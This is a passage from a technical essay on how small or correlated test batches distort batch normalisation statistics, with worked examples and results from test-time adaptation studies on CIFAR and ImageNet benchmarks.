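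If the last image instead has the value 3.6, which is as far below the true mean as 6.4 is above it, the batch mean becomes 4.7, the variance 0.765 and s = 0.875. The first image still has the value 4.2, but its normalised value rises from −1.44, which was too low, to −0.5/0.875 = −0.57, which is too high.

One extreme image can also nearly erase the differences among the others in that channel. If the last value is 25, the mean rises to 10.05 and s to 8.65, and the four normalised values become −0.68, −0.48, −0.57 and 1.73. The last value is almost at the bound, and the first two images, which were 2.04 apart in the original batch, are now only 0.20 apart.

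During training, the same dependence lets the network pick up information about one example from the others in its mini-batch. Wu and Johnson (2021), in *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm*, describe this as a subtle leakage between training samples.

### What ε prevents

With ε, the layer divides by √(s² + ε) instead of s. It can then multiply a deviation by at most 1/√ε, which is about 32 for ε = 10⁻³ and 316 for ε = 10⁻⁵. This limit keeps the variance finite for outside images even if the batch has only two or three members.

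The variance is finite but can still be very large. In a Gaussian channel with σₜ = 1 and a batch of two, the normalised value of an image outside the batch has a variance of about 81 with ε = 10⁻³ and 840 with ε = 10⁻⁵. This variance depends only on the ratio of ε to σₜ², so it is also about 840 in a channel with σₜ² = 100 and ε = 10⁻³. A fixed ε therefore limits it less in channels with larger activations.

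Within the batch, ε makes all normalised values somewhat smaller in magnitude. If the two images in a batch have values that differ by only 0.02, normalising without ε would turn them into +1 and −1, even though the difference may be pure noise. They become +0.30 and −0.30 with ε = 10⁻³, but are still +0.95 and −0.95 with ε = 10⁻⁵.

A larger ε would give more protection but would also shrink correct activations in every channel whose true variance is small. On unshifted test images, Nado and colleagues could raise ε to about 100 times its default before accuracy collapsed. Moderate increases improved calibration, the match between a network's confidence and its accuracy. So ε can be raised somewhat, but this cannot replace a larger batch.

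### The learned scale, the shift and the rectified linear unit

The layer next multiplies ẑ by γ and adds β. The multiplication scales both the error and the signal by γ, and their squares by γ², so the ratio of error to signal stays the same. Adding β doesn't change the error, since it shifts the correct and estimated values equally.

In principle, new values of γ and β could cancel the error completely:

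γ′ = γ · s/σₜ and β′ = β + γδ

Wu and colleagues use this idea to explain why adjusting γ and β can correct a shift. The formulas in their appendix invert the ratio of the standard deviations and have the wrong sign for the shift, so applying them would roughly double a small error instead of removing it. Even the correct formulas require the target moments, which are unknown, so a method that adjusts γ and β has to find suitable values another way.

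A rectified linear unit never makes an error larger. It removes the error when the correct and estimated values are both negative, because both become zero, and leaves it unchanged when both are positive. With β = 0 and a Gaussian channel, about half of the mean squared error remains, or 0.75/n. The unit also removes half of the signal's mean square, so the relative error is no smaller.

The errors also change how often the unit is active. For positive γ, it lets an image through if

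z > δ + (s/σₜ) · (−β/γ)

With β = 0, only the error in the mean affects the share of active images. A typical δ at n = 8 is 0.35 in either direction, which changes that share from 50% to either 36% or 64%.

The scale error also matters for a feature that should respond rarely. With γ = 1 and β = −2, the unit should be active for the 2.3% of images with z above 2. If s is 25% too small, the threshold falls to 1.5 and 6.7% of images activate the unit, while if s is 25% too large, the threshold rises to 2.5 and only 0.6% do. Under self-inclusion in a batch of five or fewer, ẑ cannot exceed 2, so the unit never activates, however strongly an image expresses the feature.

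This last effect matters mainly in layers where each image supplies only one or a few values. In a convolutional layer, the bound depends on the total number of values. Four images with a 7 × 7 grid supply 196 values, so the bound is about 14.

### Early evidence from training with small batches

Researchers first studied self-inclusion and batch noise as a training problem. Large networks and high-resolution images left room for only a few images on each graphics processor, and networks trained on such small batches did poorly once they switched to stored statistics.

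Summers and Dinneen measured the range of outputs in the last batch normalisation layer of a CIFAR-10 network. When each channel's statistics came from 32 values (two images, each with a 4 × 4 grid), the lowest output during training was −5.30, compared with a theoretical limit of −5.57. On test images, which were normalised with stored statistics, some outputs fell outside the limits that applied in training.

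Singh and Shrivastava saw the same mismatch in the distribution of a channel's activations in a small network trained on CIFAR-100. With 128 images per mini-batch, the distributions in training and at test time were almost the same, but with two images they clearly differed. Their method, EvalNorm, normalises each test image with a weighted average of the stored statistics and the image's own, giving the image's own a small weight. It learns two weights per layer, one for the mean and one for the variance, by matching the activations the layer produced in training.

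The test used a ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet images. Both rows use the same network weights, so the difference between them comes only from the normalisation statistics.

| Images per processor in training | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with stored statistics | 75.98% | 75.26% | 73.68% | 71.40% | 64.80% |
| Accuracy with EvalNorm | 76.20% | 75.89% | 74.87% | 73.49% | 70.98% |

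Reducing the batch size from 32 images to two lowers accuracy by 11.2 percentage points with stored statistics, and EvalNorm recovers 6.2 of those points. A network with group normalisation reached 74.78% with two images per processor. Part of the remaining gap therefore probably comes from training with noisy statistics, which cannot be corrected afterwards.

Both groups found that 1/n, a test image's share of a training mini-batch, was not the best weight for it. Singh and Shrivastava got better results with 1/n² and attribute this to the large variation among the companions' statistics, which their formula ignores. Summers and Dinneen, who independently proposed a similar method with one weight for the whole network, suspect other differences between training and use, such as the random cropping of training images. But when they recomputed the stored statistics on images without such changes,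 accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by about half a percentage point, so their explanation has little support so far.

The correction helped most when the images in a mini-batch resembled each other. Summers and Dinneen trained a CIFAR-100 network on mini-batches that each contained 128 images from only four randomly chosen classes. With stored statistics, the network classified 40.1% of test images correctly. Including each test image, with a tuned weight, in the statistics used to normalise it raised this to 62.2% without retraining.

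In all these experiments, the network was trained with self-inclusion and then run without it. A small target batch reverses this. A network trained on large mini-batches has learned to use activations well beyond ±2, and self-inclusion in a batch of four or five can then prevent such values in any layer with one value per image. The training studies make it plausible that this harms accuracy, but they did not test it.

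The noise in the estimates can even be useful during training, because the network learns not to rely on exact activations. Summers and Dinneen used ghost batch normalisation, which splits each training batch into smaller groups and normalises each group separately. The best group size raised accuracy by 5.8 percentage points on Caltech-256 and 0.84 on CIFAR-100, but accuracy fell again when the groups were too small.

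Teye and colleagues also used the noise after training. They passed each test image through the network several times, each time with statistics from a different random training mini-batch, and measured uncertainty by the spread of the predictions. On CIFAR-10, with mini-batches of 32, they scored the predictions by log likelihood, which is higher when the network assigns more probability to the correct class. A single pass scored −0.36, worse than the −0.32 with stored statistics. The average of two passes matched the stored statistics, and the average of 32 reached −0.28.

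Teye and colleagues also varied the batch size on regression tasks and found that results got worse below 16. Their averaging requires many different batches, which a system with only eight target images doesn't have. Like a single pass, such a system gets only one draw of the noise in each channel.

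## Counting the independent observations in a batch

The formulas so far assume one value per image, but in a convolutional layer each image supplies P values, one for every grid position. If the 392 values from eight images with a 7 × 7 grid were all independent, the typical error of the mean would be 5% of σₜ instead of 35%. Because positions in the same image are correlated, the real error lies between these two.

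### Variance between images and within them

A batch of two images, each with a 2 × 2 grid, has eight values per channel. Suppose that in one channel the first image has the values 1, 3, 2 and 2, and the second has 6, 8, 7 and 7. The overall mean is 4.5 and the variance is 6.75. Most of this variance, 6.25, comes from the difference between the image means, 2 and 7. The average variance within an image is only 0.5. A third image could easily have a mean of 4 or 10, so the eight values estimate the domain's mean hardly better than two independent values would.

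The law of total variance gives this split for any channel:

σₜ² = Var(image mean) + E[variance within an image]

Labatie, Masters and colleagues (2021), in *Proxy-Normalizing Activations to Match Batch Normalization while Removing Batch Dependence*, use a finer version of it to compare normalisation layers. For sampling error, the first term is the important one. The batch mean m is the average of n image means, so if the images are independent,

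Var(m) = Var(image mean)/n

This also gives a practical estimate of the error, which is the standard deviation of the n per-image means divided by √n. The estimate is itself rough when there are only a few images.

### The design effect

The same error can be expressed through the correlation between positions. Suppose every position has the same mean and variance, and let ρ be the average correlation between two different positions in an image. The sum of the P values then has variance Pσₜ² + P(P − 1)ρσₜ². Dividing by P² gives the variance of an image mean, and dividing by n gives

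Var(m) = (σₜ²/nP) · [1 + (P − 1)ρ]

The factor in brackets is the design effect, a term from survey statistics, where people in the same household or village tend to give similar answers. The effective sample size is the number of values divided by this factor:

n_eff = nP / [1 + (P − 1)ρ]

For eight images, 49 positions and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 48 × 0.3 = 15.4, so the 392 values are equivalent to about n_eff = 25 independent ones. The typical error of the mean is then 20% of σₜ. A finer grid would hardly help, because n_eff approaches n/ρ = 26.7 as P grows. Doubling the number of images would double n_eff.

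The bias of the variance estimate also depends on the number of independent observations. Since E[s²] = σₜ² − Var(m), the estimate is too low by 1/25, or about 4%. Bessel's correction with 392 values raises it by only 0.3%. Wu and Johnson count every position of every image as a sample and conclude that the correction is negligible. That is reasonable for the large populations they consider, but with eight images it leaves most of the bias uncorrected.

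The random error of the variance estimate is smaller than n_eff suggests. In a Gaussian channel it depends on the squares of the correlations, so if all the correlations equal 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 48 × 0.09 = 5.3. The 392 values then count as about 74 independent values for estimating the variance. With n_eff for the mean and 74 for the variance, the mean squared activation error falls from 0.19 for eight single values to about 0.05. The extra positions help much less in a channel that only a few images activate, because a batch may contain no image with the feature, and then none of its positions contain it.

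Treating positions as independent can make a method correct for a shift that isn't there. *NOTE* (Gong, Jeong and colleagues, 2022) corrects the stored statistics towards those of a single image only if the two differ by more than four standard errors. For the mean, it uses σ/√P as the standard error, so with 49 positions the threshold is 0.57σ. But if the average correlation between positions, ρ, is 0.3, the means of training images have a standard deviation of 0.56σ, and the threshold is only about one true standard error. In a Gaussian channel, roughly 31% of unshifted images would exceed it.

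Chen, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *Batch Normalization Sampling*, tested how much it matters which values are used to compute the normalisation statistics. They trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet with 128 images per processor but, to save time, computed the statistics from only 3.1% of the values.

| Values used for the statistics | Error on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| All values from 128 images | 29.8% |
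| A small patch from each of the 128 images | 30.4% |
| Four whole images, chosen separately for each layer | 31.7% |
| The same four whole images in every layer | 35.2% |

The last three rows use the same number of values. With ρ = 0.3, four whole images provide the equivalent of about 13 independent values, while patches from 128 images provide at least 128, because each image contributes at least one. The last two rows have similar sampling errors within each layer. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference between them to errors that are correlated across layers when every layer uses the same images.

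Chen and colleagues got much lower accuracy with points scattered at random over all images and positions than with patches, even though the scattered points should be less correlated. They suspect occasional unlucky draws, but whatever the reason, a low correlation between the values does not guarantee good training.

### Early and late layers

In a ResNet-50, the grid shrinks from 112 × 112 in the first layer to 7 × 7 in the last ones. Early channels respond to edges and textures, which usually vary a lot within an image, while late channels respond to objects or their parts, which tend to be present in some images and absent from others. Late layers therefore have fewer positions, and those positions are usually more correlated.

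The correlations in this table are assumed, not measured, and the batch has eight images.

| Channel | P | ρ | Number of values | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, local texture | 12,544 | 0.05 | 100,352 | 160 |
| Late | 49 | 0.3 | 392 | 25 |
| Late, strongly dependent on the class | 49 | 0.6 | 392 | 13 |
| One value per image | 1 | – | 8 | 8 |

The number of values falls by a factor of 256 from the first row to the second, but the effective sample size falls only by a factor of about six. For large grids, the effective sample size depends much more on ρ than on P. An early channel that measures overall brightness can also have a high ρ, particularly if exposure or fog varies from image to image. Eight images then give an effective sample size only slightly above eight, even with a 112 × 112 grid.

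### A batch of one image

With n = 1, the layer computes the mean and variance over the positions of a single image, so batch normalisation becomes instance normalisation. In the example with two images, normalising each one separately gives −1.41, 1.41, 0 and 0 for both, even though the second image had much higher values everywhere.

This happens because the layer subtracts the image's own mean. In a larger batch, part of the difference between images remains:

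image mean − m = (1 − 1/n) · (image mean − mean of the other images)

The factor is 7/8 for eight images and 1/2 for two. For a single image, the left side is zero. When each image is normalised alone, the layer's scale and shift give every image mean β and standard deviation |γ| in that channel, regardless of how strongly the channel responded.

Labatie and colleagues point out that such a channel cannot work as an ordinary detector, which has a high average response when a concept is present and a uniformly low response when it is absent. They expect the most harm in deep layers, where features represent high-level concepts. In early layers, removing each image's mean and contrast can even help, for example in networks that transfer one picture's style to another.

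Networks that were trained with ordinary batch normalisation fail almost completely in this case. Su, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling Batch Normalization for Realistic Test-Time Adaptation*, measured these errors at the highest severity:

| Benchmark | Network | Error at n = 1 | Error from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | WideResNet-28 | 89.83% | 90% |
| CIFAR-100-C | ResNeXt-29 | 98.91% | 99% |
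| ImageNet-C | ResNet-50 | 99.22% | 99.9% |

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *TTN*, found 90.00% on CIFAR-10-C and 99.04% on CIFAR-100-C with another network, WideResNet-40-2.

The loss of the image means may explain these errors. A channel with only one position would always output zero before the shift β is added, but these networks still have 7 × 7 or 8 × 8 positions at the end, so some information must survive. In the standard WideResNet design, the last normalisation layer is followed by a rectified linear unit, an average over all positions and a linear classifier. Without the rectified linear unit, the average would equal β for every image, and the network would always predict the same class.

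The rectified linear unit lets through a little information about the pattern of activity. With γ = 1 and β = 0, its average output is 0.50 if half the positions are equally high and half equally low, 0.40 if the values are normally distributed, and 0.12 if only one of 64 positions is active, however strongly. The classifier learned to use this average as a measure of a feature's strength, but the average now depends only on the shape of the pattern.

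The explanation is less complete for ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-29. Their last block adds features from an earlier block after the final normalisation, so the average may differ between images. But those earlier features have also passed through layers that removed the image means.

The pattern of errors also suggests that noise is not the only cause. On CIFAR-10-C, Su and colleagues found that going from four images to two raises the error by 7 percentage points, from 31.62% to 38.57%, and going from two to one adds another 51 points. Both steps double the sampling variance of the mean, but only the second removes the difference between images. Neither paper reports a direct test, which would restore the image means and leave the variances unchanged.

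### How the class mix moves the estimates

In late layers, much of the variation between images comes from their classes. Suppose a channel has one value per image, with a mean of 6 for buses and 0 for nine other classes. The variance within each class is 1, and all ten classes are equally common. The target mean is 0.6, and the law of total variance gives

σₜ² = 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 6² = 4.24

The second term, 3.24, is the variance between classes. With the target moments, a typical bus has a normalised value of (6 − 0.6)/2.06, or 2.6. In a batch of eight, this value depends on the number of buses in the batch. The last column uses the average m and s² for each class mix.

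| Buses among eight images | Average m | Average s² | Normalised value of a typical bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.88 | 6.4 (a later image) |
| 1 | 0.75 | 4.81 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 7.63 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 6 | 0.88 | 0 |

Normalisation removes whatever the whole batch has in common. When all eight images are buses, the layer subtracts the part of the response that identifies them as buses, and the case n = 1 is similar.

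With independent images, the last row almost never occurs, and the formula σₜ²/n already includes the error from the class mix. The variance of m is 4.24/8 = 0.53, of which 0.405 comes from the random class mix and 0.125 from variation within the classes. Choosing images so that every batch had the domain's exact class proportions would leave only the 0.125. Using more grid positions would not remove the class-mix part, because all positions in a bus image share its class.

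### Class diversity or sample count

Su and colleagues argue that the quality of the estimates depends more fundamentally on the diversity of classes in a batch than on the number of images. Small batches contain few classes, so their statistics differ from those of training batches even without a domain shift. As evidence, they plot a channel's mean in the last normalisation layer. The mean is stable with 200 images but fluctuates strongly in small batches.

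They also give a formula for the expected number of different classes in a batch of n images drawn independently from K equally common classes. Their sum simplifies to

Kn/(n + K − 1)

For ten classes, the formula gives the paper's figures of 1.82 classes on average with two images and 9.34 with 128. But it treats every possible combination of class counts as equally likely, which does not match the stated assumption of independent draws. With two images there are 55 combinations, ten with both images in the same class and 45 with the images in different classes. Under independent draws, each of the 45 is twice as likely as each of the ten, because the two classes can come in either order. The chance that both images share a class is therefore 10%, whereas the formula implies 10/55, or about 18%.

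The correct expectation follows from the chance (1 − 1/K)ⁿ that a given class is missing:

K · [1 − (1 − 1/K)ⁿ]

| Images | Classes according to Su and colleagues | Classes under independent draws |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.82 | 1.90 |
| 8 | 4.71 | 5.70 |
| 16 | 6.40 | 8.15 |
| 64 | 8.77 | 9.99 |
| 128 | 9.34 | 10.00 |
| 200 | 9.57 | 10.00 |

The error does not refute the general argument, since small batches do contain fewer classes, but it makes diversity appear to grow more slowly than it does. With ten classes, a batch of 64 is already almost certain to contain all of them, so any further improvement must come from better class proportions or less noise within the classes.

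The experiments by Su and colleagues do not separate diversity from sample count, because they increase diversity by averaging statistics over successive batches, which also increases the number of images behind each estimate. Their ImageNet-C results also show that a batch can reduce error without covering most classes. A batch of 64 can contain at most 64 of the 1,000 classes, yet using its statistics reduces the error from 82.00% to 68.60%.

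Uneven class frequencies also seem to do little harm by themselves. In *DELTA*, Zhao, Chen and Xia (2023) tested batch estimates on CIFAR-100-C with independently drawn images. Accuracy was 64.6% with balanced classes and 64.2% with the more uneven of two class distributions. Having many images and classes in a batch is not enough under every kind of shift. In *Test-Time Batch Statistics Calibration for Covariate Shift*, You, Li and Zhao (2021) report that even batches of 200 did worse than the stored statistics on Office-Home, a collection of everyday objects in different visual styles. They attribute this to a mismatch between the new statistics and weights trained with the old ones.

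The evidence supports only the claim that a batch's class mix matters to the extent that it differs from the domain's. For independent images, a larger n automatically reduces this difference.

### Streams sorted by class or time

Real images often arrive in runs. A car on a motorway sees mostly other cars for an hour, and then pedestrians and bicycles in town. If a batch lies entirely within one run, its images are correlated with each other just as positions are within an image, so the design effect applies again. Let r be the correlation between images in the same run, with one value per image:

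Var(m) = (σₜ²/n) · [1 + (n − 1)r]

As n grows, this approaches rσₜ² instead of zero. With r = 0.3, eight images from one run are equivalent to 2.6 independent images, and 64 are equivalent to 3.2, with an upper limit of about 3.3 for any number of images. In the bus example, a run of buses gives a mean near 6 however long it is, while the domain's mean is 0.6. Reducing the error further requires images from other runs. Eight runs of eight images are equivalent to about 21 independent images, over six times as many as 64 from a single run.

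The error is also hard to notice because successive batches from the same run agree closely, which makes the estimates look precise. The standard error calculated from the image means is too small as well, because it assumes that the images are independent.

Gong and colleagues explain that averaging over a batch is supposed to cancel differences between images that do not help to identify the class. In a correlated batch these differences do not cancel, and normalisation can remove content useful for prediction along with the style of the domain. *Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios* (2023) likewise finds that batch statistics fail to normalise features correctly on correlated streams.

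Dependence between images can lower accuracy by more than adaptation would otherwise raise it. On CIFAR-100-C, Zhao and colleagues measured 53.5% accuracy without adaptation. Batch estimates raised it to 64.3% when the images arrived independently but lowered it to 27.3% when they arrived in a dependent order. Both streams had balanced classes overall. Moving averages over successive batches brought accuracy on the dependent stream back to 63.5%, which suggests that the ordering, rather than the images, caused most of the loss.

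A further experiment varied the strength of the dependence with a concentration factor. The smaller the factor, the more the images of a class cluster.

| Stream | Accuracy on CIFAR-100-C | Accuracy on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Any order, stored statistics | 53.5% | 18.0% |
| Independent, batch estimates | 64.6% | 31.5% |
| Factor 1.0, batch estimates | 53.0% | 21.8% |
| Factor 0.5, batch estimates | 49.0% | 19.2% |
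| Factor 0.1, batch estimates | 35.2% | 12.1% |

Even the weakest dependence cancels the gain from batch estimates on CIFAR-100-C. On ImageNet-C, batch estimates keep a small advantage over the unadapted network until the clustering becomes strong, partly because that network performs so poorly there.

These streams are artificial, but video produces the same problem. On short segments from YouTube-BoundingBoxes, a collection of videos with labelled objects, batch estimates reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 74.0% to 51.4%. The classes are also uneven, but the results with independent images suggest that dependence is the main cause of the drop.

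A much milder dependence can matter during training. *Batch Renormalization* (2017) describes a network trained on mini-batches that contained two images of each label. With stored statistics, the network reached only 67% accuracy, much less than after training on independent mini-batches. Accuracy improved when the test batches also contained such pairs and were normalised with their own statistics. The network had apparently learned to rely on the presence of a second image with the same label.

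### Several domains in one batch

Independent images are not enough if they come from different domains. A server may receive photographs from many cameras at once, some foggy and some dark. If a share w_d of the images comes from domain d, with mean μ_d and variance σ_d², large batches give

m → Σ w_d μ_d and s² → Σ w_d σ_d² + Σ w_d (μ_d − m)²

The last term is the variance between the domain means. Lim and colleagues use the two-part version of this formula to combine batch estimates with stored statistics.

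Suppose half of a batch comes from the target domain of the earlier example, with mean 5 and variance 1, and half from a second domain with mean 1 and the same variance. The mixture has mean 3 and variance 1 + 4 = 5. After normalisation, the first domain has a mean of 0.89 and the second a mean of −0.89, and both have a standard deviation of 0.45. Neither has the mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1 that the next layer was trained on. A larger batch would only make the estimates of the mixture's mean and variance more precise.

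The mixture can still be better than the stored statistics, which in the example were a mean of 2 and a variance of 4. Normalising with the stored statistics would give the two domains means of 1.5 and −0.5, so for this channel the mixture helps the first domain and harms the second.

On CIFAR-10-C, Su and colleagues compared batches drawn from one corruption at a time with batches that mixed all 15. The unadapted network had an error of 43.50%. With 200 images per batch, adaptation reduced this to 20.35% for single corruptions but only to 33.77% for the mixture, so mixing removed more than half of the gain. Increasing the batch size from four images to 200 reduced the error by 11.3 percentage points for single corruptions but by only 7.0 for the mixture.

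Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt in the Wild*, argue that each distribution ideally needs its own statistics. When they adapted a ResNet-50 to ImageNet-C, accuracy on mixed corruptions was lower than the average accuracy on separate ones, at every severity shown. Networks with group or layer normalisation were more stable. The adaptation methods also updated weights, so the comparison does not measure the effect of the statistics alone. The standard benchmarks avoid mixing distributions because each test set has only one corruption, as *MixNorm* (2021) also notes.

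## How the error passes through the layers to the prediction

A ResNet-50 contains 53 batch normalisation layers. Each one estimates its statistics from the same few images, and after the first layer, the inputs also contain the effects of errors in earlier layers. The next normalisation layer removes some of these errors completely, and the rest may grow or shrink on the way to the prediction.

### Errors that the next layer removes

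Between two normalisation layers there is usually a rectified linear unit, followed by a convolution that computes weighted sums of its input channels. Leave out the rectified linear unit for now. If the first layer's means are wrong but its standard deviations are right, its output in channel c is z_c − δ_c for every image, and a channel of the next layer receives

h = Σ w_c (z_c − δ_c) = Σ w_c z_c − Σ w_c δ_c

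The last sum is the same for every image. With weights of 2 and −1 and shifts of 0.4 and 0.1, for example, h is 0.7 too low for the whole batch. The batch mean of h is also 0.7 too low, so subtracting it removes the inherited shift exactly. This second mean still has its own sampling error, because it comes from the same few images, but the first error does not add to it.

Convolutions that pad the edges of the grid with zeros are a small exception. The shift does not affect these zeros, so the constant differs at the edges and does not cancel completely there.

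The result is different if the system stores the statistics of one batch and uses them for later images. In the original batch, the first layer's output and h both had a mean of zero, so the stored mean for the second layer is zero. For later images, h averages −0.7, and subtracting zero leaves this shift in place. If the system normalised the later images with their own statistics, their average would be zero at every layer. A domain shift persists in the same way in a network that keeps its statistics from the training data.

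### Errors that survive

A scale error that is equal in all channels also cancels, because the next layer divides by a standard deviation that contains the same factor. But sampling errors differ between channels. Suppose h = z₁ − z₂ and an image has the value 2 in both channels, so h should be 0. If the first channel is 20% too large and the second 20% too small, h is 2.4 − 1.6 = 0.8. If the channels are independent, the standard deviation of h is 1.44, so the normalised value is 0.55 instead of 0.

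No choice of mean and variance for h can correct this, because the weighted sum now mixes the two features in the wrong proportions. Even with perfect statistics in the second layer, the mean squared error over Gaussian images is 0.04.

The rectified linear unit also prevents a shift from cancelling. Suppose three images have correct values of −1, 0.2 and 1, all shifted down by 0.4. The unit should output 0, 0.2 and 1, but it outputs 0, 0 and 0.6. The errors are 0, −0.2 and −0.4. Subtracting the next mean removes their average and leaves errors of 0.2, 0 and −0.2.

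In a Gaussian channel with β = 0, a small shift δ affects only the half of the images for which the unit is active. If the weight is 1, then after the next layer subtracts the mean, about half of the images are δ/2 too high and half are δ/2 too low. The error was the same for all images but now differs between them, so subtracting the mean in later layers cannot remove it.

### An illustration with 20 layers

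A simple recursion shows how such errors could build up. Let e be the mean squared activation error in one layer, f the fresh sampling error that each layer adds, and a the carry-over factor, by which the inherited squared error changes from one layer to the next:

e_next = a · e + f

The numbers in the table are an illustration, not measurements. They use f = 0.01, roughly the one-layer error with 150 independent Gaussian values.

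| Carry-over factor | Layer 1 | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.010 | 0.034 | 0.045 | 0.049 |
| 1.0 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| 1.1 | 0.010 | 0.061 | 0.159 | 0.573 |

Suppose each layer multiplies the squared error it receives by a and adds new error f = 0.01. If a = 0.8, the squared error levels off at f/(1 − a) = 0.05, and 1.4% of the first layer's contribution remains at layer 20. If a = 1.1, the first layer's contribution has grown sixfold by layer 20, so the early layers contribute most to the error there.

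In the earlier example, eight images with a 7 × 7 grid gave a fresh error of about 0.05. This makes every entry five times as large, so the last one becomes 2.9. That is impossible, because even two unrelated normalised values have a mean squared difference of only 2. The recursion therefore holds only while errors are small. It also assumes that fresh and inherited errors are uncorrelated, even though every layer uses the same images. This reuse raised the error rate in the training experiment by Chen and colleagues.

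### Growth in random networks, decay in trained ones

*A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (Yang, Pennington and colleagues, 2019) calculates how gradients change with depth in fully connected networks with random weights. With rectified linear units and large batches, the squared gradient grows by a factor of 1.467 per layer. A gradient measures how strongly the output reacts to a small change in an earlier layer, so small random errors grow at the same average rate.

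As in the one-layer case, a rectified linear unit halves the mean squared error, but it reduces the variance of a Gaussian signal more, from 1 to 0.341. The next normalisation layer scales this variance back up to 1, so the squared error grows relative to the signal by a factor of 0.5/0.341, or 1.467. The growth is faster in smaller batches, where the formula of Yang and colleagues gives factors of 1.52 for 32 examples, 1.79 for eight and 3.08 for four. A change that disappears when the layer subtracts the batch mean has a factor of 0, consistent with the cancellation above.

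They also ran two mini-batches of 64 data points, differing in only one point, through a linear network. The mini-batches became less and less alike with depth. The other 63 points were identical at the input, so only the batch statistics could have made their activations differ between the two mini-batches.

These results apply to very wide networks without skip connections, before any training. After a single training step, the gradients varied far less between layers. In *Towards Training Without Depth Limits*, Meterez and Immer (2023) constructed a linear network with batch normalisation whose gradients stay bounded at any depth, even before training, provided that the input examples are linearly independent.

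Joudaki, Daneshmand and Bach (2022), in *On Bridging the Gap between Mean Field and Finite Width*, showed that with batch normalisation, the difference between a finite-width network and an infinitely wide one levels off with depth instead of growing. Their proof assumes that the distribution of activations settles down exponentially fast. The result concerns errors from limited width, so it does not imply that sampling errors from a small batch level off too.

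In a trained network, the carry-over factor can be well below 1. In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) added Gaussian noise to the input of individual layers of a 19-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. The noise had 10% of the input's norm, and its relative effect shrank rapidly in later layers.

Their explanation is that trained weights amplify the directions that contain the signal, while random noise spreads over all directions. Suppose a layer with four directions doubles the component in the signal's direction and halves the other three. The squared signal grows by a factor of 4 and the squared noise by only 1.19 on average, so the ratio of squared noise to squared signal falls to 30% of its previous value. Sampling errors may fade more slowly, because a scale error is proportional to the signal and so lies partly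 in the same directions.

Skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, probably also help. *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) reports that 20-layer and 32-layer networks were less sensitive to noise in their weights when they had skip connections.

### Build-up from small batches and small training sets

Wu and Johnson measured the build-up more directly. They passed 10,000 ordinary ImageNet images through a trained ResNet-50 in batches, normalised each batch with its own statistics, and pooled these into one mean and variance per channel. Their pooling formula includes the variance between batch means, so batch size affects the pooled statistics only in layers after the first, whose inputs have already passed through layers with noisy statistics.

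| Images per batch | 2 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on ImageNet with the pooled statistics | 34.4% | 32.3% | 32.0% | 32.0% |

All four columns use the same 10,000 images, so the difference of 2.4 percentage points must come from errors passed on between layers. Averaging over many tiny batches therefore does not fully replace using a larger batch. This network was trained with only two images per normalisation batch, and the test involved no domain shift.

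Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into the Estimation Shift of Batch Normalization in a Network*, compared the stored statistics with the values that each layer would need on the test data. They define the estimation shift magnitude (ESM) of a layer as

ESM_μ = ‖μ̂ − μ̃‖ and ESM_σ = ‖σ̂ − σ̃‖

Here μ̂ and σ̂ are the stored means and standard deviations of all channels, and μ̃ and σ̃ are those of the layer's inputs when the trained network processes the test set. The bars stand for the square root of the sum of squares. If the standard deviations of two channels are off by 0.6 and −0.8, ESM_σ is 1. The measure is not relative to the size of the activations, so layers with larger activations tend to have a larger ESM, which makes layers harder to compare.

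The experiments used 20-layer fully connected networks, with 128 units per layer, trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST. In the first experiment, the training and test sets were the same 10,000 images. During the first 30 passes through the data, the moving averages lagged behind the changing weights, and the estimation shift magnitude (ESM) tended to be larger in deeper layers. It later fell to nearly zero in every layer.

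In the second experiment, the networks learned from only 32 to 1,024 of these images. All the networks reached zero training error, but the ESM stayed above zero. It was larger with fewer training images and again tended to be larger in deeper layers. With 32 training images, the test error was 73.02% with batch normalisation and 57.73% without it.

This experiment measures stored statistics fitted to small training sets, not estimates from small target batches. The weights were also learned from just 32 images, and removing batch normalisation changes how a network learns, so the statistics alone may not account for the 15-point difference. In both cases, though, wrong statistics in one layer change the inputs of the next. The experiment most closely resembles a system that stores the estimates from a few target images and applies them to later ones. If each batch uses its own statistics,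 every layer centres its inputs again, which removes part of the error from earlier layers.

### A per-sample layer between two batch layers

Huang and colleagues then replaced every other batch normalisation layer in the MNIST networks with group normalisation. The ESM of the remaining batch normalisation layers fell and was about the same at every depth, and the test error also fell.

Group normalisation limits the build-up of error because it rescales each image by that image's own statistics. If an earlier error makes all of an image's activations in a group 30% too large, the group's standard deviation is also 30% too large, and the division cancels the error. The next batch normalisation layer then receives inputs of roughly the same size as in training. Errors that differ between the channels of a group do not cancel.

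The same idea works in larger networks. ResNet-50 has 16 blocks, each with three batch normalisation layers. Replacing the middle normalisation layer in each block with group normalisation raised accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images from 76.29% to 77.40%. Using group normalisation throughout gave only 75.73%. For MobileNet-V2, a small network for mobile devices, the gain was 1.9 percentage points with a well-tuned training schedule.

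Huang and colleagues also multiplied the stored means and variances in some layers of the trained ResNet-50 by random factors near 1. When they disturbed only one layer, the ordinary network still lost considerable accuracy, while the mixed network hardly changed. This test is closer to the situation with a small target batch, but real sampling errors are not proportional to the mean. It barely changed means near zero, although these are as hard to estimate as any others. The mixed design also requires training a new network, so it can't help one already in use.

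### Re-estimating a single layer

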